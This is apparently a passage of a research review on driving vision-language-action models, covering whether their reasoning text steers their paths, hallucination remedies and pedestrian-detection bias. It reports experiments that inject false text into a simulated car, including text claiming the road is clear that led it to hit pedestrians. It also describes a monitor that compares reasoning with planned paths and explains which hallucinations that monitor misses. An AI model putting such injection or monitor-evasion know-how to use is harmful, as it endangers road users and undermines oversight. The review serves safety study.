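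| Other inputs available | OpenREAD | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and motion history | No effect | No effect |
| Cameras only | No effect | No effect |
| Motion history only | Some effect | No effect |
| Neither | Clear effect | No effect |

Alpamayo 1.5 and OpenREAD both planned to keep driving when text ordered an emergency stop, as long as they had the camera images. Deleting only the reasoning did not noticeably change Alpamayo 1.5's path and changed OpenREAD's somewhat.

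Chembu and colleagues conclude that the action expert, the network in Alpamayo 1.5 that produces the trajectory, never reads the reasoning. One scene is too little evidence for such a broad conclusion, especially when the cameras clearly showed a green light and an open road. It is also odd that replacing the text had no effect even when the cameras and motion history were hidden. This could mean that the model ignores text, or that the replacement text never reached the action expert.

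The same benchmark includes a larger test of about 1,000 what-if questions, such as what the car would do if the light were red. ORION's planned path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases, and Alpamayo 1.5's did in 34.0%. Because the false premise came from the question rather than the model's own reasoning, this test measures something closer to following instructions.

### Edited text in hundreds of scenes

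In October 2026, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* reported a much larger experiment on four models. The researchers edited each model's own reasoning trace and had the model plan again from the same images. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler, or changed the decision it stated. For instance, they changed "nudge left" around a truck on the right to "nudge right" around a truck on the left.

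A model might react to any change of wording, so the researchers also gave it a paraphrase with the same meaning. For each scene they calculated:

effect of an edit = (shift in the path after the edit) − (shift after the paraphrase)

The table gives the average effect in metres. ORION's results come from DriveLM, and the others from 349 real driving events in an NVIDIA dataset. The last column gives each model's shift when the researchers blanked the cameras, for comparison with its other results.

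| Model | Text deleted | Filler text | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 0.112 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.178 | 0.194 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 0.022 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 0.070 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 0.475 | 3.28 |

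Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. In Alpamayo 1.5, deleting the text had almost no effect, but all three changes of meaning moved the path, by 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. Rewriting the decision moved the end of the path by 2.1 metres on average, more than half the width of a typical lane if the shift is sideways.

This contradicts Chembu and colleagues' finding that text has no effect on Alpamayo 1.5. The larger study is better evidence because it measured the shift in metres over hundreds of events, while Chembu and colleagues judged the spread of five curves in one event. The results may still be compatible for that scene, because if text has a fifth as much influence as the cameras, its effect could be too small to see when the road is plainly open.

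When the researchers edited objects out of the images, the models' explanations changed, but the path did not always match the new explanation. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 had planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the researchers removed the truck, the model's explanation changed to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same.

A further test used unedited scenes in which the model's text described a move to the left or right. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes, and Alpamayo 1.5's did in 71 of 155, about the rate expected by chance. AutoVLA's high score is surprising because the meaning of its text has little effect on its path. However, AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could determine the direction in both the text and the path. The test may underrate Alpamayo 1.5 because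 it judged direction by where the path ended, and a slight move to the left on a road that bends right can end on the right.

### False text in a moving car

Those experiments examined planned paths in recorded scenes. In VLADriveBench, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the text while the car drove in a simulator, so each altered plan changed the model's next input. As a control, they fed the models their own text through the same mechanism, and the planned paths did not change.

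ORION responded to new text but not to its meaning. The researchers took a trace that ORION had written before braking and injected it throughout a drive on an empty road. The trace shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 metres. Of the texts the researchers wrote themselves, only an instruction to accelerate made ORION brake more than usual.

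Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the text. On the same empty road, text reporting a car ahead slowed it enough that after 5.9 seconds it had travelled 20.1 metres less than with its own text. Text reporting a pedestrian reduced the distance by 14.9 metres. Neither hazard existed, so these runs directly support the second premise. On the suburban street where the model had stopped for speed bumps and animals it had invented, it reached the end of the route in every trial when the injected text was an instruction to accelerate.

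The researchers then tested the third premise by putting a real obstacle on the road and injecting text saying that the road was clear. Alpamayo 1.5 always stopped without that text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It never hit a stopped car that filled the lane.

These results probably exaggerate the danger on real roads. The simulator's unfamiliar images likely gave Alpamayo weaker visual evidence than real ones would, and Nguyen and colleagues treat the sizes of the effects as upper bounds. They also repeated the false text at every step, whereas a spontaneous hallucination may disappear at the next step. The pattern is still worrying, because text had the most influence where an obstacle was hard to see, and OpenREAD responded to text only when it had no camera images. Darkness or a dirty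 lens could both make a false sentence more likely and leave less visual evidence to outweigh it.

### Functional and faithful reasoning

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that selects the action. The 11.8% improvement in *Lost in Fog* is evidence that Alpamayo-R1's reasoning is functional, but the improvement could occur even if the explanation were wrong about why the car acted.

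One strict test of faithfulness is to overwrite the model's text, for example by changing "keep lane" to "turn right". To pass, the car must turn right, and the camera image must have no other way to restore the original plan. Alpamayo 1.5 falls well short of this standard because its path depends far more on the image than on the text.

The team first checked whether better driving comes with better reasoning. An annotator compared 200 pairs of responses from Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The annotator judged whether the two explanations in each pair differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. Reinforcement learning often improved the trajectory even when the explanation stayed the same or got worse. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the explanation also improved, but the researchers found the overall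 link between explanation and trajectory weak and inconclusive.

The researchers then trained a planner to give more consistent explanations. The planner writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, then produces a path. A second model, Pinocchio, checks five links in this process, including whether the description fits the image and whether the path carries out the decision. Pinocchio was trained on labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the link. The planner's training rewarded accurate paths and links that Pinocchio classified as consistent.

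The table compares three versions on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States.

| What the training rewarded | Consistent overall | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate path only | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Reasoning that matched an expert's | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Accurate path and Pinocchio's checks | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

The faithfulness gains of 4% and 18% reported in the paper are differences in percentage points. But the path error was just under 4% higher than with training for accuracy alone. Gemini labelled Pinocchio's training data and also scored the final test, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's particular judgements.

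Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a planner can pass every consistency check and still compute its path without using the text, so "faithfulness" overstates what the checks establish. In VLADriveBench, for example, ORION's text and commanded speed agreed at least 74% of the time in every situation, yet scrambled words affected the model as much as coherent ones.

The team also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The planner trained with Pinocchio gave an appropriate explanation and a matching path in 7.6% of them (about five scenes), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. These counts are too small to establish that training for consistency makes a car safer in emergencies.

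### The trade-off between safety and explanation

If the model's text does not affect how the car drives, a hallucinated sentence may do no harm on the road, but the car's explanation is useless to an investigator. Suppose an ORION-like car hits a cyclist, and its log describes the road as clear. The model may have failed to detect the cyclist, or it may have detected the cyclist and planned badly for an unrelated reason. Even a true sentence in the log would not identify the cause, so the investigator would have to rerun the model with altered images and text. A developer who trained the model not to produce the false sentence might leave the real fault in place.

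If training makes the car's actions depend more on the model's text, the log becomes more informative, but false text becomes more dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues found that the text's effects on driving were three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1 than in Alpamayo 1.5. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement between the newer model's text and its actions. That is plausible, but Alpamayo 1.5 also had a stronger language model and more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

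Such training might also make the text less accurate. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% of CausalDriveBench's questions correctly, while Cosmos-Reason 2, the general model that Chembu and colleagues treat as its parent, answered 70.6%. They suspect that rewarding agreement with ordinary trajectories discouraged correct reasoning about unusual situations. They base this on comparing three models with different rewards, none of which they retrained. Random guessing would have scored 45.8%, and the benchmark counted unreadable answers as wrong, so some of the drop may come from formatting errors.

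### A monitor that compares the text with the path

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) proposed using the reasoning trace as a specification. If the model writes that it will stop, a monitor checks that the planned path stops. They collected 150 pairs of traces and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator that reconstructs real drives. Annotators judged 50 of the traces unreliable, 43 of them because they made claims that the scene did not support. In 26 of the other 100 pairs, the path did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

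The monitor gives a language model the trace and a list of the car's planned positions, speeds and accelerations. The language model scores their agreement from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. Positions alone can be misleading on a bend. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a trash bin, and the car did move left within its lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. But because the road curved right, the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. The best version of the monitor therefore uses a detailed map to add the car's distance from the lane centre to the list.

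| Monitor | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74 matching pairs) | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrases and rules | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5, no lane data | 18 | 15 | Not measured |
| Claude Opus 5.5, lane data | 21 | 4 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, lane data | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Jev 1.14, lane data | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

Alpamayo produces a new plan every tenth of a second. Jev, which outputs probabilities instead of writing an answer, is nearly as fast, but it raises false alarms on almost a third of the matching pairs. When used as a safety alarm, the version with Opus 5.5 and lane data flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths and 18 of the 91 safe ones. It flagged seven of the 15 unsafe paths in a separate set from hazardous scenes.

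Requiring two alarms in a row reduces false alarms. With the small model Qwen3.5-4B as the judge, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 58% to 88%, but the share of mismatches caught fell from 88% to 60%. The monitor also has no data on other vehicles, so it has to guess whether the car is keeping its distance from the one ahead.

A more basic problem with hallucination is that the monitor relies on the text being true, and in this test people had removed the unreliable traces beforehand. If an invented obstacle makes the car brake, the text and the path agree, so there is no mismatch for the monitor to detect. If the car drives correctly despite the invented obstacle, the monitor should report a mismatch. It is therefore weakest against the hallucinations that affect the driving. A developer would need to check the description against the scene and, separately, check the path itself.

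### When another module reads the output

Some driving systems are built so that a false description can change what the car does. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 171 papers, classifies systems by the form in which the next stage uses the intermediate result. It counts an object's coordinates as language if the model writes them and continues reasoning from that text, and as spatial data if a planner converts them into a box that the car must avoid. The planner uses the box to calculate the path, so an invented box can change the path. In one system the survey describes, a language model receives a list of detected objects and follows fixed steps to produce brake and speed commands.

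Connecting a language model to a planner does not guarantee that the meaning of the model's description affects the driving. ORION compresses its reasoning into a numerical signal for its planner, and the planner responds to nonsense. It is safe to assume that a false description changes what the car does when a program assigns a fixed meaning to the signal and acts on it. Waymo's World Decoder, which takes a language model's hints as one input among several, falls between these cases.

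Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h in the right-hand lane of a road with two lanes in its direction. Both lanes are open, but the language model hallucinates a roadworks sign closing the right-hand one.

In a VLA, the action expert receives that sentence together with image data showing an open lane. A model like ORION might continue at 50 km/h, because the sentence's meaning has little influence on its path. The log would contain a false statement, and a monitor of the kind Yu and colleagues built would probably raise an alarm about a safe path. If the car braked hard in response to alarms, the monitor would create a hazard. A model like Alpamayo 1.5 might slow down or drift left, most likely in poor visibility, and the monitor would detect no mismatch between the path and the text.

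Suppose the language model instead sends the planner a false signal meaning "right lane closed, limit 30 km/h", and the planner has a rule for roadworks. The car will slow down every time it receives this signal. At a gentle 2 metres per second squared, this takes 2.8 seconds and about 31 metres, and a driver following too closely could run into the back of it. The camera image shows that the lane is open, but this planner never receives the image, so it can't use it to correct the error. The planner also has a list of nearby vehicles from the other sensors, so it can still avoid moving left into an occupied lane.

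This second design also gives an investigator a record of the false signal, when it arrived and the rule it triggered. Engineers can limit the damage by deciding what each signal can make the car do. For example, they could let a reported roadworks sign lower the car's speed but require the map or another sensor to confirm the sign before the car changes lane.

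## Detecting and reducing hallucination

A planner could also give less weight to descriptions with low confidence scores, which a developer can calculate from the model's word probabilities. For example, the planner might act on a reported roadworks sign only when the score is above 90%. How well this rule works depends on how closely the scores match the actual accuracy of the descriptions.

### Measuring confidence

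A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this ideal. The tester sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

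Suppose a model answers 100 questions about traffic lights. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right, or 75%. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence and gets 22 right, or 55%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 5 percentage points. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the answers, so it is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 percentage points.

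A model's confidence can have a low ECE and still be useless for deciding which answers to reject. For example, a model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence has an ECE of zero. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 100% and a random ranking scores 50%. The traffic-light model scores about 61%.

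### Confidence in bad visibility

*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) applied both measures to five models small enough to be considered for use in a car. Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma4-E4B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B are general-purpose models. DriveFusionQA-4B is tuned for questions about driving, and Alpamayo 1.5 can both answer questions and plan a path.

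The questions came from four datasets. DrivingVQA draws on French driving theory tests. NuScenes-QA-mini covers multi-camera scenes from Boston and Singapore, with questions about which objects are present, how many there are and what they are doing. STRIDE-QA Bench has questions about distances and headings, and an answer counts as correct if the distance is within 25% and the heading within 10 degrees. Open Spatial Reasoning has 50 questions about three-dimensional layout. The researchers used all 50 of these and at least 1,000 questions from each of the other datasets.

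They made four damaged copies of every image. The glare copy has a bright spot at a random position, and the fog copy has a patchy white haze. The motion blur copy is smeared sideways by 15 to 34 pixels, and the lens occlusion copy has two to four blurred oval patches. The table compares clean images and glare images on NuScenes-QA-mini.

| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, glare | ECE, clean | ECE, glare | AUROC, clean | AUROC, glare |
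|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% | 29.5% | 49.5 | 63.4 | 67.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% | 29.8% | 54.7 | 63.3 | 63.5% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% | 37.2% | 29.5 | 40.4 | 64.7% | 52.1% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% | 36.4% | 23.8 | 22.0 | 61.6% | 54.9% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 50.0% | 45.1% | 19.1 | 21.9 | 51.7% | 55.2% |

Under glare, Qwen3.5-9B's calibration error rose by about as much as its accuracy fell, which means its confidence hardly changed. If the model was overconfident throughout, as calibration errors this large suggest, its average confidence was about 92% with clean images and 93% with glare. A planner with a 90% confidence threshold would probably have accepted most of its answers under glare, although seven in ten were wrong.

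Qwen3.5-9B lost no more than 1.5 points under the other kinds of damage. Alpamayo 1.5's largest drop came from lens occlusion, which cut its accuracy from 50.0% to 43.6%. DriveFusionQA-4B became slightly more accurate under all four kinds of damage, but its AUROC fell each time. The lower AUROC means that its uncertainty predicted its errors less well, which a test of accuracy alone would not have shown.

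The AUROC figures use an uncertainty score that combines the spread of the model's predictions with a measure of how much the important parts of the image contributed to the answer. Even with this score, AUROC on DrivingVQA stayed between 48.7% and 57.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Accuracy there changed by at most 2.2 points, probably because a model can answer many theory questions from the rules of the road without a clear view. On STRIDE-QA Bench, no model got more than 20% of answers right. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's AUROC was 33.6% with clean images, so its score tended to rank wrong answers above right ones.

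### Training a model to abstain

A developer can also train a model to decline to answer when it lacks evidence. The DriveAnswer benchmark includes a training set for this purpose. Five models without this training answered 30% to 71% of the benchmark's questions without enough evidence. The benchmark's images are undamaged, so a program that checked only for blur or fog would not detect that evidence was missing.

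Locating the right object does not prevent hallucination. Nguyen and colleagues found that, on questions about motion, Qwen3-VL-8B drew accurate boxes around all the relevant evidence 52% of the time, but almost never abstained when it had no way to tell whether the object was moving.

The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-4-12B on both versions of each question. If X⁺ is the input with enough evidence and X⁻ the input without it, the training minimises:

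loss = ½ × [CE(output for X⁺, correct answer) + CE(output for X⁻, "abstain")]

CE stands for cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the desired output. The first term penalizes a model that always abstains, and the second penalizes one that always answers.

| Model | Answered without enough evidence | Correct with enough evidence | Correct on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
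| Gemma-4-12B, before | 30.42% | 67.31% | 44.35% |
| Gemma-4-12B, after | 0.42% | 81.52% | 81.20% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before | 50.74% | 54.81% | 17.42% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, after | 1.70% | 84.17% | 82.86% |

Accuracy on answerable questions also rose, so the models did not achieve this by refusing every difficult question. Additional training in drawing boxes around the evidence hardly changed the answers, but it raised the share of questions on which Gemma-4-12B handled both versions correctly and located all the evidence, from 42.8% to 62.4%.

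The training and test questions cover different scenes, but both sets come from the nuScenes dataset and had evidence removed by the same procedure. The models may therefore have learned partly to recognise that procedure. DriveAnswer contains no artificial fog, glare or blur, so the results do not show that a trained model would abstain when the camera lens is muddy.

### Contrastive decoding

Other remedies leave the model's training alone and change how it chooses words. Contrastive decoding compares the model's predictions with and without a clear image. As *MAD* (2026) explains, a word that the image supports should lose much of its score when the image is degraded, while a word that comes from the language prior should keep a similar score. The method works in four steps:

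1. The model scores every possible next word using the clear image.
2. It scores them again using a degraded image.
3. The program combines the two scores for each word.
4. The model chooses a word from the new scores, and the process repeats for the next word.

The combined score is:

new score = (1 + α) × score with clear image − α × score with degraded image

The number α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that with the clear image "green" scores 2.5 and "red" scores 2.0, so the model would wrongly write "green". With the degraded image, "green" scores 2.4 and "red" scores 0.5. If α is 1, the new scores are 2.6 for "green" and 3.5 for "red", so the model writes "red" instead. The correction works here because the score for "red" depended more on the image. If degrading the image had lowered the score for "green" more than the score for "red", the same formula would have strengthened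 the mistake.

Developers can produce the second set of scores by adding noise to the image, transforming it, altering the instruction or using text alone (*Contrast Where It Matters*, 2026). Any of these methods can also penalise harmless words. *Beyond Logits* (2026) points out that a model with a degraded image still gives high scores to common words such as "the" and "of", because it can still apply grammar. Many versions therefore include a filter that keeps only words the model rated as plausible with the clear image.

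The filter makes it hard to tell what causes the benefits. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *CONCOR* that switching it on reduced hallucinations for all four methods they tested, even though it did not change the contrast between the two sets of scores. Contrastive decoding also raised the proportion of descriptive words, such as adjectives and numerals. This added detail can cause new errors later in the text. When the researchers started descriptions with extra adjectives and other details, but no extra objects, the share containing an invented object rose from 20.0% to 31.7%.

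Another weakness of yes-or-no tests is that overall accuracy can stay the same while the types of error change. With the image-noise method, a model correctly confirmed objects 76.6% of the time, up from 74.4%, but it also affirmed absent objects 10.4% of the time, up from 8.1%. Overall accuracy stayed at 83.1%. A driving system with the same change in errors would miss fewer pedestrians but report more imaginary ones.

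CONCOR avoids these problems by comparing the scores for real and absent objects directly, at the same point in the text and before any filtering. It uses 2,000 everyday photographs, each paired with five candidate objects. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B when only one of the five was present. Without contrastive decoding, the model chose correctly 71.1% of the time.

| Method | What it alters | Correction favoured the real object | Errors fixed | Errors introduced | Accuracy | Accuracy at triple strength |
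|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | Image, by adding noise | 41.6% | 62 | 100 | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | Instruction | 93.6% | 135 | 8 | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | Internal image data | 74.7% | 288 | 81 | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | Internal image data | 98.3% | 255 | 15 | 83.1% | 87.2% |

VCD, which uses a noisy image, pushed the model in the wrong direction more often than not. SID fixed the most errors but introduced 81 new ones, and it performed worse with a stronger correction. For a car, the introduced errors deserve separate attention because the unmodified model would have got those cases right.

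A method that works on one model may not work on another. ICD reduced the accuracy of InstructBLIP-7B from 47.2% to 41.7%, while AvisC improved all four models that Chen and colleagues tested. The experiments used older general-purpose models, so AvisC's results are a reason to try it on a driving model but only weak evidence that it would work there.

### Attention correction

Attention correction acts earlier, on the model's attention weights. Sun and colleagues identified the attention heads most responsible for hallucination in LLaVA-1.5, then developed a method called AIR to adjust them. At each word, AIR checks how much attention each of the 20 most responsible heads gives to text. If it exceeds a threshold, AIR multiplies the head's text weights by 0.1 and its image weights by 3.5. It then evens out the weights so that no single token dominates.

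After the multiplication, a head that had given text four times as much attention as the image would give the image almost nine times as much as the text.

On everyday photographs, AIR reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that contained an invented object from 51.8% to 28.8%, while VCD increased it to 59.4%. Most of AIR's benefit came from shifting attention to the image, which alone reduced the share to 32.1%. AIR also raised LLaVA-1.5's score on a test of general ability from 27.6 to 32.0. A rival method that also adjusts attention heads reduced the share of descriptions with invented objects to 35.2% but lowered the general score to 23.5, so developers have to test for lost abilities as well as hallucinations.

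Increasing a model's attention to the image does not always help. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) reports that low attention to the image predicts hallucinated words in LLaVA-1.5, but that methods which intervene at every word over-correct when the model is already using the image properly. AIR's threshold limits this risk but does not remove it, because AIR applies the same multipliers to a slight excess as to a large one. A driving model also needs its text input, which may contain the navigation instruction. Weakening that instruction's influence could make the model take the wrong exit even if it describes the junction correctly.

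### Visual evidence augmentation

Sometimes a model attends to the right part of the image and still gives the wrong answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found this pattern in several families of VLMs. The deeper layers concentrated on the relevant region even when the answer was wrong. Their remedy, visual evidence augmentation (VEA), makes that region stand out:

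1. Using about 100 images in which people have marked the evidence, the developer finds the 10% of layers whose attention best matches the marks. This happens once per model.
2. For a new question, the program averages those layers' attention to each patch of the image.
3. It removes isolated spikes and smooths the result into a mask.
4. It darkens the areas that received little attention, to no less than half their original brightness.
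5. The model answers the question from the altered image.

VEA improved exact answers by an average of 5.67 points across eight models, but the test questions were mostly about documents and text in photographs. Mammen and colleagues tested it on driving. The table shows the change in accuracy on clean images, in percentage points.

| Model | DrivingVQA | NuScenes-QA-mini | STRIDE-QA Bench | Open Spatial Reasoning |
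|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +3.20 | −0.18 | +6.00 | +8.00 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | +1.30 | +1.25 | −0.90 | 0.00 |
| Gemma4-E4B | +0.80 | −0.81 | −1.10 | −12.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | +0.50 | −4.03 | +3.30 | −4.00 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | +7.40 | +7.97 | −4.10 | +4.44 |

Gemma4-E4B's loss of 12 points on Open Spatial Reasoning amounts to six answers, because there are only 50 questions. With lens occlusion, the same model gained 8 points, or four answers. Alpamayo 1.5's gain of 7.97 points is much firmer evidence because it comes from more than 1,000 questions. The gain shrank to 3.22 points under glare and grew to 8.50 with lens occlusion.

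With VEA, Alpamayo 1.5 lost accuracy on STRIDE-QA Bench under every condition. With clean images, its accuracy fell 4.10 points from 9.5%, a large share of its original score. Mammen and colleagues attribute the loss to questions that depend on motion, since brightening part of an image adds no information about how the scene changes over time.

Two details make Alpamayo 1.5's gains harder to interpret. For this model, the researchers used a separate version of VEA that drew on layers 0, 2, 4 and 13 of 36, although Liu and colleagues' explanation depends on deep layers. The researchers also list a limit of 512 tokens per answer for the VEA run on DrivingVQA, compared with 128 for the standard setting, so some of the gain on that dataset may come from longer answers. Alpamayo 1.5's ECE and AUROC both got worse on DrivingVQA as its accuracy improved, so a planner would have had more right answers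 but less help in spotting the wrong ones.

### Choosing the most consistent caption

The low-rank method of Long and colleagues needs no access to the inside of a model. It collects several captions of one scene and selects the one closest to what they have in common. In the main test, three small VLMs supplied ten captions per scene. A language program converted each caption into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, and these lists became the rows of a matrix M. A standard technique called singular value decomposition then split the matrix:

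M = R + E

R is the simplest approximation that retains at least 95% of the variation in M, and represents the consensus. E is the remainder. The hallucination score for caption i is the length of its row in E, the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

h(i) = ‖E(i)‖

The method selects the caption with the lowest score. If nine captions mention parked cars and a pedestrian and the tenth adds a bus, the tenth will usually have a larger remainder.

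When Long and colleagues chose among several models' captions for 300 still frames from nuScenes, 87% of the selected captions contained no hallucination, compared with 71% to 80% of the individual models' unfiltered captions. When the models instead debated and revised their captions over two rounds, 79% to 82% contained no hallucination. Choosing among captions from a single model raised the rate by only one to seven percentage points. The researchers had reduced the images to about 400 by 300 pixels and chosen settings that encouraged varied answers, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often good models err on clear images.

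Long and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot correct an error that all the models share. It may also penalise a true statement that only one model makes. If only one caption out of ten mentions a cyclist half hidden behind a van, the method may discard the most important observation in the scene. Because it rewards agreement, the method can also favour vague descriptions. In the researchers' example, the caption with the best score mentioned parked cars, a pedestrian and light traffic but did not give the colour or type of any vehicle.

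### Computing time and missing road tests

The studies of contrastive decoding, attention correction and caption selection used single still images. The studies of VEA and abstention training included images from several cameras and short sequences of frames, but all of these came from recorded drives. None of the experiments tested a remedy on a moving car, even in simulation.

| Remedy | Test images | Computing time | What the developer needs |
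|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention training | Recorded driving scenes | None added after training | Ability to retrain the model |
| Contrastive decoding | Everyday photographs | A second prediction for every word | The model's word scores |
| Attention correction | Everyday photographs | None added, according to Sun and colleagues | Control of attention weights |
| VEA | Documents, photographs, recorded driving scenes | Usually under 1 s added, up to about 3 s | Attention weights |
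| Low-rank selection | Still driving frames | 0.84 s per scene in total | Several captions |

At 50 km/h, a car travels about 12 metres during the 0.84 seconds that the low-rank method takes, and 42 metres during VEA's worst delay of 3 seconds. Long and colleagues call their method practical for real-time driving, but it is too slow for a VLA that plans every tenth of a second. It would be fast enough for an adviser that reports on a road closure 200 metres ahead. Both methods would also suit labelling training footage, where a delay of a few seconds per scene endangers no one.

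### What the car should do when the model abstains

DriveAnswer gives a model credit for abstaining but does not test what the car does next. The right response depends on the model's job. If the model advises the planner, the planner can ignore the model for the moment and rely on the other sensors, but it must not treat the abstention as a report that the road is clear. The scene may be one of the unusual ones the developer added the model to handle.

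A cautious planner would therefore choose a speed at which the car can stop within the distance that its other sensors confirm is free. If that distance is 25 metres, the system takes one second to react and the car brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the highest safe speed is about 35 km/h. Slowing down also gives the cameras time to collect more evidence. If the model abstained because a single frame could not show whether a van was moving, another frame half a second later may show whether it is.

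The car needs a trajectory at every moment, so a VLA that steers it can abstain only if the developer has provided a separate fallback planner. In a level 2 car, the system should alert the driver early and keep control until the driver responds. A level 4 car has no driver to alert, so the fallback must be able to stop the car in a safe place.

Braking hard at every abstention would create a new danger. Before training, Gemma-4-12B declined to answer 6.5% of the DriveAnswer questions for which it had enough evidence. At that rate, a car that queried the model once per second would get about four needless abstentions a minute. A safer response would be to ease off the accelerator at the first abstention and stop only if the model keeps abstaining and the other sensors cannot confirm a clear path. In thick fog both conditions may hold, and the car should then pull over while it can still see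 enough to do so.

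## Bias in how the system treats different people

Researchers use the word "bias" for three different faults in driving systems. The first is unequal detection, as when the software fails to register women waiting at a marked crossing more often than men. The second is an unequal decision, as when the software registers a woman at the crossing but the car drives past, although it would have stopped for a man in the same place. The third is unequal treatment of drivers. Some systems give the model a profile of the driver, and its answer about a traffic light or a cyclist may change with the driver's described gender, age or race.

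Each fault needs a different remedy. Adding lidar or radar can reduce unequal detection, because these sensors may register a person whom the camera software missed. They cannot correct an unequal decision, because the system has already detected the pedestrian. A safety check that only detects impending collisions would not help either, since a car that passes someone on the pavement is not about to hit them. For the third fault, the developer can leave personal details out of the prompt.

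### Who goes undetected

Researchers began testing conventional pedestrian detectors for bias before driving systems used language models. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) found that the leading detectors of the time performed clearly worse on children. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from Europe and the United States. Annotators labelled the gender and age of clearly visible pedestrians, and the skin-tone labels for the American images came from an existing set. The table gives the share of each group that the detectors missed, averaged over all eight.

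| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Light-skinned people | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Dark-skinned people | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults, and children's smaller size is a likely reason. A 1.1-metre child 25 metres away looks as tall in the image as a 1.7-metre adult 39 metres away. If height in the image were all that mattered, a detector that first picks up the adult at 39 metres would not pick up the child until 25 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers that 14-metre difference in one second.

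More accurate detectors did not close the gap between adults and children. Faster R-CNN missed 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children, while PRNet missed 44.7% of adults and 61.3% of children. The night figures for children are less certain because they come from only about 70 children.

By day, the detectors missed women and men at similar rates, but at night six of the eight missed women significantly more often. The evidence on skin tone is mixed. Li and colleagues found no significant difference on average, though three detectors missed light-skinned people more often. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study which found that detectors were less precise for darker-skinned people in poor light.

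Small samples make it hard to tell whether such differences are real. *InsightBoard* (2026), a paper on a tool for monitoring fairness during training, lists 2,883 light, 847 dark and 6,614 unknown skin-tone labels in a sample from the same American dataset. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving System*, warn that driving datasets have too little variety in age, sex and skin tone, and that models trained on them may be less safe for underrepresented groups.

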